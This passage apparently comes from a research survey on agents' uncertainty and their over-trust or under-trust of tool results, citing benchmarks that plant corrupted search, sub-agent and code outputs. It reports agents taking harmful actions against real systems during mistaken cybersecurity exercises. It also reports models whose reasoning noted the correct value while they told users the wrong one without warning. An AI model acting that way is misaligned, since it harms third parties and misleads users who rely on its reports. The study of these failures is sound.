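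The table shows how often each score assigned more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one, averaged over the three models. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. All the scores that involve the model's answers use semantic entropy.

| Uncertainty score | Flowers | Diabetes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Tool only | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Full formula, with estimated corrections | 0.71 | 0.65 | Not tested |
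| Shortcut | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The shortcut did better than the full formula because the researchers had to estimate the subtracted terms from only 30 questions. Most of the shortcut's advantage over resampling came from the tool's entropy, which was already a better guide than the model's answers.

However, the classifier's entropy showed almost exactly when it was guessing, which is true of few real tools. It picked a class at random on half of the questions and strongly favoured the right one on the other half, and its reported probabilities were accurate in both cases. In the more realistic search test, the gain over the tool's entropy alone was only 0.02. With the Mistral model, a score based on the token probabilities of the final answer did better than either version of the shortcut.

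### Where the shortcut fails

Suppose the classifier gives 90% to diabetes and 10% to no diabetes, and draws its verdict with those probabilities, as in the experiments. The prompt fixes the tool call, so both terms for the call are zero. If the model always repeats the verdict, resampling its answer with the verdict held fixed gives zero entropy, but the full entropy, which includes the variation in the verdict, is 0.47 bits. The table compares this model with three that make less use of the tool.

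| What the model does | Answer, given the verdict | Verdict | Verdict, given the answer | Full entropy | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the verdict | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Follows it half the time, otherwise answers "treatment 1" | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Always answers "treatment 1" | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.47 |

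The shortcut overestimates the answer's uncertainty whenever the model ignores the tool, because it includes variation in the verdict that doesn't affect the answer. In the last row it gives 1.47 bits, although an answer with two possible values can have at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

The shortcut can also underestimate uncertainty. Suppose the model is equally likely to look up part 201 or part 210, and the tool always returns 12 for the first and 45 for the second. The answer has 1 bit of entropy, all from the choice of call, but the shortcut gives zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) provides a benchmark for measuring uncertainty about the call.

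Even the full entropy measures how much the answer varies, not how likely it is to be wrong. The model that always answers "treatment 1" has zero entropy, even though the classifier gives a 10% chance that the patient needs treatment 2. For that model, the shortcut's overcount is a more useful warning of error than the full entropy.

A tool that is wrong in the same way every time is worse, because no term in the formula reflects its error. If the inventory tool reads the wrong warehouse's records on every call and the agent repeats the figure, all five terms are zero and every answer is wrong. A tool that reports probabilities can also understate its uncertainty. A classifier that reports 99% confidence but is right only 70% of the time contributes 0.08 bits of uncertainty, when its actual accuracy justifies 0.88. The harness can correct this only by comparing the classifier's past verdicts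 with checked answers.

Models also make consistent mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), methods that rely on disagreement do worse than chance on such errors. Reasoning seems to make them more common. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

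### When the tool reports no probabilities

Most tools return a value with no probabilities attached, so H(z|a) is unknown. Oh and colleagues used an agent's token probabilities to estimate the uncertainty of messages from a simulated user, but the estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) finds that most methods in this area help an agent decide whether to call a tool and don't address errors in what the tool returns.

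A practical alternative is to get several results, draw several answers from each, and compare the spread between calls with the spread within one call. For numerical answers, the law of total variance separates the two exactly:

total variance = average variance within a call + variance between the calls' average answers

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same law to self-improving agents. Their scores can vary between runs, because each run can produce a different agent, and between evaluations of the same agent.

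Suppose the stock agent estimates how many days the stock will last, and its estimates vary a little because it has to guess the daily demand.

| Calls | Results | Answers in days | Variance within a call | Variance between calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 45 | 10, 11, 12 | 0.67 | Unknown |
| The same call twice | 45, 45 | 10, 11, 12 and 10, 11, 12 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Inventory tool and warehouse system | 45, 12 | 10, 11, 12 and 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 16 |

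Repeating the call shows no difference because the cache returns 45 both times. Switching tools shows that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the source. Varying a call, for instance by rewording a search, can also show that the results depend on the wording.

If most of the spread is between calls, the agent should find out which result is right. If most of it is within a call, more calls won't help, because the uncertainty comes from the model's knowledge or reasoning. In the example, the agent would need better information about demand. If there is little spread of either kind, the answer is stable but could still be wrong.

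The same comparison works for answers in words. The harness calculates the entropy of all the answers together and subtracts the average entropy of the answers within each call. Suppose it calls the 90/10 classifier ten times, gets nine verdicts of diabetes and one of no diabetes, and the model repeats each verdict. The difference is 0.47 bits, and calculating it doesn't require the classifier to report a probability. If the model ignored the verdicts, the difference would be zero, so this method avoids the shortcut's overcounting. Ten calls give only a rough estimate, though, because there is a 35% chance that all ten would return the same verdict and the measured difference would be zero.

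Some evidence suggests that varying the calls helps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025) tested five search systems built on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. Each uncertainty-estimation method generated ten more answers and measured how many matched the original.

| How the further answers were produced | Different documents retrieved | Score (0.5 is chance) |
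|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents and rewrite only the ending | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| Start again from the question | 15.4 | 0.74 |
| Restart from a random step | 16.4 | 0.77 |
| Deliberately change a step | 24.7 | 0.82 |

The last method rewords a query, tells the model to treat what it has found as unhelpful, or has it check its final answer and search again if the check fails. These changes affect the model's reasoning as well as which documents it retrieves, so the new documents may not account for all of the improvement. All the documents also came from one 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and no rewording would reveal a mistake repeated throughout that copy.

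Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute in long tasks, as Oh and colleagues point out, so an agent should use it only for the one or two results that decide the outcome, and only on calls that read information. In longer runs, one result can affect many later steps. *UProp* (2025) estimates how much of a step's uncertainty comes from earlier steps by sampling alternative decisions along a run.

### Search tools, code interpreters and stated confidence

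Asking a model how confident it is takes much less computation than repeated sampling, but using a tool can itself change the confidence the model states. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues, discussed earlier for two sets of questions, compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. One answered from memory, one had a prompt that let it use a tool, and one had also been trained to use the tool well through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The table gives each version's average stated confidence on questions that all three got wrong, with its accuracy on the whole set in brackets.

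| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | Search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
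| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

As before, confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code on all five sets, even with prompting alone. Xuan and colleagues think this happens because a code interpreter's feedback includes syntax errors and crashes, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it is irrelevant. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to be sure.

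The design cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because the model had search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. The model's confidence in its wrong mathematical answers also started at 97%, so it could fall much further than it could rise. A model that is 87% confident in a wrong answer is still badly overconfident.

Adding any text to the prompt might also make a model more certain. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, gave two older models retrieved documents and measured their uncertainty from sampled answers. On questions about lesser-known facts, Llama 2's semantic entropy fell from 4.86 without documents to 4.37 with an irrelevant one and 3.19 with the right one. But when an irrelevant document left the answer unchanged, uncertainty usually rose slightly. Much of the average fall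 therefore probably came from questions where the document changed the answer. Extra text also can't explain the results for code, where confidence fell even though the interpreter's output made the prompt longer.

Copying could also contribute to the effect of search. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) finds that retrieved documents inflate the token probabilities of search agents, because words are easy to predict when they are already in the model's context. However, the study measured token probabilities, not the confidence that models state.

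The feedback explanation fits the wider evidence best if what matters is whether a failure is visible, whatever the tool. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested how well stated confidence predicted success on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps where a failed run looks clean. Stated confidence scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, while a method that looked up similar past runs scored 0.86. In two other environments, where the record shows the failure, every method based on self-assessment was already close to its ceiling.

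On this view, code that runs and prints a wrong answer should make a model as overconfident as a bad search result does. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to judge finished work on 100 difficult coding tasks. They expected success rates of 73% for GPT (actual 35%), 77% for Gemini (actual 22%) and 61% for Claude (actual 27%). The agents could read the code but not see test results, so this shows overconfidence about code when feedback is missing.

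Larger search agents are overconfident too. In *BrowseConf* (2025), when agents stated 90% to 94% confidence in their answers to hard web-search questions, they were right at most 53% of the time. Their stated confidence was still useful for ranking answers, because accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models from six developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on questions whose evidence was buried among other material. Of 167 wrong answers, 72% were given with at least 80% confidence, although a provisional rescoring lowered that share to about half.

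Neither result shows that search caused the overconfidence. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search helped in economics and sports but often had no effect or did harm in politics and technology. It also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions. So the effect of search probably depends on the task.

### Training a model to state its confidence honestly

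Xuan and colleagues' proposed remedy is to reward a model for honest confidence while it learns to use the tool. The model has to give a confidence q with every answer. An existing reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and q. Their version keeps right and wrong answers further apart:

- A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²).
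- A wrong answer earns −β₂q².

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. With both equal to 1, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Existing reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Right | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 | −0.81 |

Under the existing reward, wrong and right answers score the same when the model reports no confidence, so a model can do fairly well by answering wrongly and reporting no confidence. The new reward removes this tie. If the two weights are equal, the expected reward is also highest when q matches the model's true chance of being right.

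Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. For the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, the existing reward reduced this error from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The new reward reduced the error only to 0.30, with accuracy at 46%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions from outside the training data, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Two larger models also improved.

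The method also helped agents with a code interpreter, but it reduced calibration error proportionally less on hard problems. The error fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024. The trained agent was still far too confident on competition problems, even though code interpreters had seemed to reduce overconfidence.

This kind of training teaches a model how reliable its tool is on average, so its confidence will be too high if the tool later gets worse without any visible sign.

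## Measuring whether an agent trusts its tools too much or too little

Changing a tool result and seeing whether the agent's answer changes with it measures the result's influence more directly than the agent's stated confidence, which doesn't reveal that influence. An agent over-trusts a result when it gives the result more weight than its reliability warrants, and over-discounts it when it gives too little. To detect both errors, a test needs wrong results that the agent should reject and correct results that it should accept.

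### How to build the test

For each question, the researcher runs the agent in three ways:

1. Without the tool, several times, to find out whether the model already knows the answer.
2. With a correct tool result.
3. With a corrupted copy of the same result, in which only the part that answers the question is different.

The corrupted runs give two measures. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the planted value ends up in the final answer, counting only runs in which the agent received it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

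An agent can have a high adoption rate without over-trusting its tools, because tools supply information the model lacks. The stock agent can't count the parts on the shelf itself, so it should usually report the tool's figure, even though that figure will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the model can answer 60 correctly without tools. The table compares three possible agents.

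| Agent | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always ignores the tool | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the tool only when it doesn't know the answer | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The third agent is clearly the best, but its adoption rate is 40%. The second agent has a perfect score on both measures of over-trust, and only its accuracy with correct results shows that it is useless as a tool user. An agent that distrusts everything would therefore score best on a test that contains only bad results.

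*HealthContradict* (2025), a study of conflicting medical evidence, defines two error rates. The first is the share of a model's wrong answers that stay wrong after it reads correct evidence. The second is the share of its right answers that become wrong after it reads incorrect evidence. *MemToC* (2026) applies the same idea to tools and covers every combination of a right or wrong model with a right or wrong tool. The table gives its results for four small instruction-tuned models.

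| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right on its own | No conflict | Kept its right answer in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| The model is wrong on its own | Followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% of cases | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases |

These models usually followed the tool's result, whether or not it was right. If they had been tested only with correct results, they would have appeared to use tools well.

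A high override rate is also not always a sign of bad judgement, because an agent doesn't know which of its own answers are right. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions of some type, the tool is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. The tool is right and the model wrong on 38% of questions, while the reverse is true on only 3%. An agent that follows the tool whenever they disagree will be right more often than one that keeps its own answer, even though every question in that 3% counts as an override. If the model were right on 98% of questions, the figures would be 1.9% and 4.9%, and the agent should keep its own answer.

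### How often wrong results reach the answer

Yang and colleagues ran the most complete test of this kind in September 2026, with 14 models and three tools:

- Web search. Agents answered 418 factual questions with a live search engine, and a second model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer.
- A sub-agent, which is another language model that does part of the work. Agents asked it to summarise papers and novels, and one main claim in each summary was false.
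- A code executor. Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems, and software multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

A question counted as known if the model got it right in at least two of three runs without the tool. The table gives averages over the 14 models for these plausible errors.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
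|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The search results show why the two rates have to be separate. Models knew the answers to about half of the questions, and they still adopted the wrong value on more than half of those. On the questions whose answers they didn't know, they must have adopted it roughly 80% of the time, which is not a fault in itself.

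The sub-agent's rates look low partly because an agent can leave a claim out of its own summary. When six of the models received correct summaries, their final summaries were right about the main claim only 68.1% of the time. The same six models had an adoption rate of 39.0%, so they passed on false claims a little over half as often as true ones.

The rewritten search results never contained the right answer, so further searches only added support for the wrong one. The code executor altered its output by the same factor on every call, so rerunning the program seemed to confirm the wrong number. An agent could have exposed this fault by printing a known number, such as 1. But real interpreters seldom miscalculate, so the code results are better evidence about whether agents can detect a rare fault than about whether they trust interpreters too much in ordinary work.

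Trust also varied by tool within the same model. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the wrong code outputs but 67.7% of the wrong search answers. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without help but had an override rate of 60.2% with the executor. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate for search, at 41.1%.

Larger models did better, but on a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%, because there were few questions on which Sonnet 5 both knew the answer and received the planted value.

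On Yang and colleagues' harder tasks, the override rate was 47.3% for search questions that needed several facts and 21.4% for arithmetic in word problems. On a task that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models' accuracy fell from over 98% when the tools returned correct results to between 20% and 26% when both tools were corrupted.

The override rate was highest, at 91.9%, on questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read. This figure is weaker evidence of over-trust than it appears, because many of the overridden answers were probably lucky guesses. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, and the models averaged only 40.3% without the tool. If a model guessed at random each time, about 16% of the questions would still count as known. An agent should abandon a guess when a sub-agent that has read the document reports a different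 answer.

### What makes a wrong result persuasive

For the search questions, Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of wrong answer. The examples are for the question "Who is the German chancellor?"

| Planted answer | Example | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible real value | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| An invented name, or an absurd number or date | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |
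| The answer to a different question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |

Invented names probably did better than unrelated answers, such as the number 11, because a model can't rule out that someone it has never heard of took office after its training cutoff.

In the arithmetic test, agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong outputs that had the right sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. The size of the error mattered less, as adoption fell only from 35.5% to 24.5% when the error grew from a factor of about 2 to 101. Agents also adopted far more wrong logarithms (57.1%) than wrong sums (13.0%), which fits the earlier finding that models mostly catch errors in calculations they can do themselves.

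A result that contradicts the model's memory deserves more weight if the fact changes often. The adoption rate rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 66.1% for slow-changing facts and 76.6% for fast-changing ones, but the override rate stayed almost the same, at 53.9%, 53.6% and 56.1%. The rise in adoption therefore seems to come mostly from models knowing fewer of the fast-changing answers. On questions they did know, they made almost no allowance for whether the answer could have changed. For example, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal in orbit when they had no tool, but several switched to Albert II after reading the doctored results.

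The same information can also affect a model differently depending on its source. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same kinds of wrong content as a tool result, as something the user reported, or as text under a "Context" heading. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong content.

| Content | From a tool | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
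| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made little difference for summaries and a moderate difference for search results. For code output the difference was very large, because the models nearly always rejected a wrong number from the user and did the calculation themselves. This may be partly because the prompt for the code executor told agents to use it, while the other two versions gave them no executor. When the numbers were correct, the models' greater caution toward the user lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points. Researchers therefore can't measure trust in a tool by pasting its output into a prompt.

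### Noticing a conflict without telling the user

An agent that adopts a wrong value could still warn the user that it had doubts. In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained the planted value included a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, gave most of these warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%.

The agents had often noticed a problem. Most made more tool calls when the results were wrong, especially with the code executor. The table shows what two Qwen models wrote in their final reasoning before answering with a wrong number from the executor.

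| Model | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the right value | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

So in most of these runs, the model's reasoning included the right number, but the model reported the wrong one. The conflict label also covered remarks about rounding and formatting, but the mentions of the right value are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4 nano mentioned the right value in only 0.4% of comparable runs, though OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned it more often.

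*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found a similar gap when models read passages that contradicted their knowledge. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. In every model, flagging a conflict was strongly associated with keeping the original answer, so users who received a wrong value were the least likely to get a warning.

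A test that scores only the final answer would not distinguish agents that never notice an error from agents that notice it and carry on. The first kind needs better error detection, while the second needs to act on the errors it detects.

### False evidence in larger tasks

*EnvTrustBench*, a project draft from May 2026, tests agents on their actions rather than their answers. In one case, an agent must decide whether a database migration can go ahead. A misleading record lists the compatibility checks as passed, although the true state requires the migration to stay blocked. The benchmark has 55 such cases, with false evidence in files, logs, command output, stored notes and programs. Agents completed the wrong action in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%).

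The harness made a large difference. Qwen3.6-Plus took the wrong action in 68.7% of runs in Codex and 90.2% in OpenClaw, with three other harnesses in between. The model mattered at least as much. In Claude Code, the rate of wrong actions ranged from 55.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest overall, to 90.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The benchmark reports no runs with correct evidence. An agent that refused every migration would pass the example above, and its score would not show that it also refused safe migrations. Some of the false evidence is adversarial, so 83.3% is not an estimate of how often agents fail when a tool makes an ordinary mistake.

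*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much task success falls when tools return bad results or users send confusing messages. It tested 24 models on customer-service, everyday-task and search benchmarks. Together, the two problems reduced success by an average of 20.8% relative to clean conditions. Faulty tools lowered success more than confusing users did. GPT-5.2, for example, completed 81% of tasks on one benchmark under clean conditions, 72% with confusing users and 61% with faulty tools. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a user meant, but can't reconstruct a missing fact about the environment.

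A fall in success doesn't show that the agents trusted their tools too much, because the most damaging fault was a tool that failed to run, which gives an agent no result to trust. Wang and colleagues also tuned the faults to reduce one strong model's success (o3's) as much as possible while keeping each task solvable, so the losses are probably larger than ordinary faults would cause.

The two studies had different results on whether reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models usually lost a larger share of their success, and that some treated the noise as an important clue and built an argument around it. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors with all three tools. For the smaller Qwen model, the override rate for search was 38.5% with reasoning and 75.2% without. A model can keep more of its correct answers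 and still fail many more tasks, since tasks also fail when a tool returns nothing useful.

Most of these studies introduced errors deliberately. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that tools made on their own. Their agent answered questions about images using tools that read text and found objects. They had the agent pick an answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other calls didn't change whether the answer was right.

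They then examined a sample of calls in which the tool was wrong and the agent had been right beforehand. The agent's answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Liu and colleagues call this a rough estimate because a model judged which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the sample. The rate is much lower than the override rates for search, probably in part because many natural errors are irrelevant to the question. It may still overstate over-trust, since some answers could also have changed after a correct result.

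A direct contradiction had a much stronger effect. When a report said that the tool had not found an object that was plainly in the image, the model gave an average probability of 14% that the object was visible, compared with 99% when the report agreed with the image. An instruction to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the 14% to 46%. The instruction did no harm when the report agreed with the image, but the experiment did not include cases in which the tool was right and the model had misread the image, which is when distrust would do harm.

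### When agents ignore correct results

Over-discounting matters even when it is rare, because most tool results are correct. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and returns 1,000 results to an agent that doesn't know any of the answers. Adopting 68% of the 50 wrong results would cause 34 mistakes from over-trust, while ignoring just 4% of the 950 correct results would cause 38 from over-discounting.

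*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks, the agent needed a tool, which returned a value that contradicted what the model was likely to remember. The agent was right if it used the tool's value. The table shows two ways in which agents relied on something other than that value.

| Model | Never called the tool | Called it but ignored the result |
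|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.87% | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.80% | 1.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.64% | 4.41% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.17% | 5.48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.23% | 11.17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.64% | 30.43% |

The two Llama models had the highest rates of ignoring tool results, and the other 17 models were all below 6%. Most models were much more likely to skip the tool than to ignore what it returned. A skipped call is harder to classify, because the agent may have trusted its memory too much or failed to see that the task needed a tool.

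Models ignored tool results most often in finance. Excluding the Llama models, the median rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use the share prices and company valuations they remember instead of the tool's figures. Both medians come from a simple program that sometimes counted a correct paraphrase as an ignored result.

ToolFailBench and the corrupted runs of Yang and colleagues both give agents tool results that contradict the model's memory, but they score the agent's response in opposite ways. An agent that always follows the tool would do well on ToolFailBench, because it would ignore no results, and badly in the corrupted runs, where its override rate would be 100%. A good score on either test alone shows only whether the agent tends to favor the tool or its memory.

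Agents can also ignore correct information they found or stored themselves. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system supplied the latest correct value in 55 of the hardest episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In other cases, agents seem to ignore a result but never looked at it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents with a chemistry simulator that produces very long reports. When the harness replaced the full report with a table of contents, the agents computed the right value about as often as before but gave it as their answer less often. Three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. Tests of over-discounting, like tests of adoption, therefore need to record whether the agent saw the result.

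In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use a complete solution they come across while working. On a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in 37% to 50% of cases. In simulated apps, the documentation described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". Agents saw this description in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for information they expect and fail to react to anything else. But some agents may have noticed the solution and avoided it because using it looked like cheating.

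A more serious example comes from Anthropic, which published an assessment of four incidents in September 2026. Its models were doing cybersecurity exercises that the prompts described as simulations without internet access. The models were mistakenly connected to the real internet and took harmful actions against real systems. The assessment found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, a tendency Anthropic calls "biased reasoning".

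Anthropic measured this for one model, Claude Mythos 5, by showing its tool results from the incident one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's own reasoning had clearly reached that judgment for about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27%. The comparison is not entirely even, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not, but the unaddressed results account for only part of the gap.

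The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the context led it to interpret that evidence differently. The false statement in the prompt gave it reason to assume at first that everything was simulated. It was reasonable to keep that assumption after a few ambiguous signs, but not after a long series of them. When Anthropic made the evidence clearer, the model more often acknowledged that its surroundings might be real, yet mostly continued anyway. It abandoned its plan only after an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet. Newer models showed less biased reasoning in later tests. Gemini 3's refusal to accept the date was a milder case of the same pattern.

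### Whether one agent can have both faults

Three models took part in both ToolFailBench and the tests by Yang and colleagues, and each made errors in both directions.

| Model | Override rate, search | Override rate, code | Ignored results in ToolFailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.0% | 49.1% | 5.48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.5% | 42.8% | 4.30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.6% | 14.9% | 2.68% |

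The model that overrode its own answers most often also ignored the most results. If each model had a fixed level of trust, this one should have ignored the fewest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the tests used different questions, but the figures are consistent with some models being generally worse at telling good results from bad ones.

Individual runs show the same mixture of too much and too little trust. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one task in which Gemini 3 Flash accepted a tool's verdict on something the tool had not checked, and another in which it made up results without calling the required tool. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), agents sometimes abandoned a correct answer they remembered because a search returned nothing, and sometimes settled for a plausible guess from memory without looking it up.

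One explanation is that a model resists a tool result that contradicts its knowledge only when something prompts it to recall that knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested followed a contradicting document at least 95% of the time when they only had to read it, even if they knew the fact well. They resisted more, especially on well-known facts, when the set-up also prompted them to recall what they knew. This could explain why agents rejected a wrong number from a user but accepted it from a code executor, since the executor gave them a reason not to calculate. It doesn't explain why the Qwen models that had already written down the right value still reported the wrong one.

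Another explanation is that agents readily accept results that let them continue with their plan and tend to overlook those that would require a new one. A wrong search answer lets the agent finish, and a false report that the checks passed lets the migration proceed. Using the unexpected solutions in the experiments by Engländer and colleagues would have required a change of approach, and the signs that the system was real in Anthropic's exercises were a reason to stop. Competition from memory better explains the ignored results in ToolFailBench, because using the tool's value would have finished the task just as easily.

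A test could separate the two explanations by using facts the model can't know in advance and varying both whether a result is true and whether it lets the agent carry on. For example, the stock agent might read a false count that allows it to finish, or a true notice that the warehouse has suspended all orders. If it accepts the count and disregards the notice, its memory can't be the cause, because it couldn't have known the stock level or the suspension beforehand.

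## Changing how agents weigh tool results

A remedy for over-trust has to make an agent adopt fewer wrong results without making it use fewer right ones, so each method needs two numbers: the adoption rate with wrong results and the accuracy with correct ones. How to trade one against the other depends on f, the share of the tool's results that are wrong:

net gain = f × (fall in adoption) − (1 − f) × (fall in accuracy)

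This favors the remedy because it counts an answer as right whenever the agent rejects a planted value, even though the agent may still give a different wrong answer.

### Prompts

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. COMPARE tells the agent to check the claim its answer depends on against what it already knows and the constraints of the task. VERIFY tells it to run one follow-up check, using a substantially different query or calculation, if a result conflicts with its knowledge or those constraints. DISCLOSE tells it to give the user the competing claims and the basis for each. In the table, the first number is accuracy when tool results are correct, and the second is the adoption rate when they are wrong.

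| Tool | No added instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

COMPARE lowered adoption most for search, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.3 points. If 5% of search results were wrong, COMPARE would prevent about 4 adoptions per 1,000 results and cause about 31 new errors. The two numbers would be equal only if 30% of results were wrong. At the 5% rate, VERIFY would prevent about 3 adoptions and cause no new errors, so it is the better default.

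Nearly all of COMPARE's accuracy loss in search came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The average of the other five models was almost unchanged (94.9% to 94.8%). In the runs with wrong results, Qwen3-30B received the planted value 49% of the time under COMPARE, down from 90%. The instruction probably led it to answer from memory without searching, and it gets 42% of these questions right from memory alone.

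The raw rates also overstate COMPARE's effect. GPT-5.4 mini's raw adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, but it fell only 3.1 points on questions where the model received the planted value under both prompts. Under COMPARE, the model also received the value on 85 other questions and adopted it on only 13 of them, which lowered the raw rate. On matched questions, COMPARE reduced search adoption by an average of 5.3 points and VERIFY by 4.0.

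COMPARE helped most on questions a model could probably answer correctly without the tool. It reduced search adoption by 12.6 points for facts that never change and by 4.3 points for fast-changing ones. VERIFY's follow-up queries in the search test went through the same doctored tool, so an agent with an independent second source might gain more from it.

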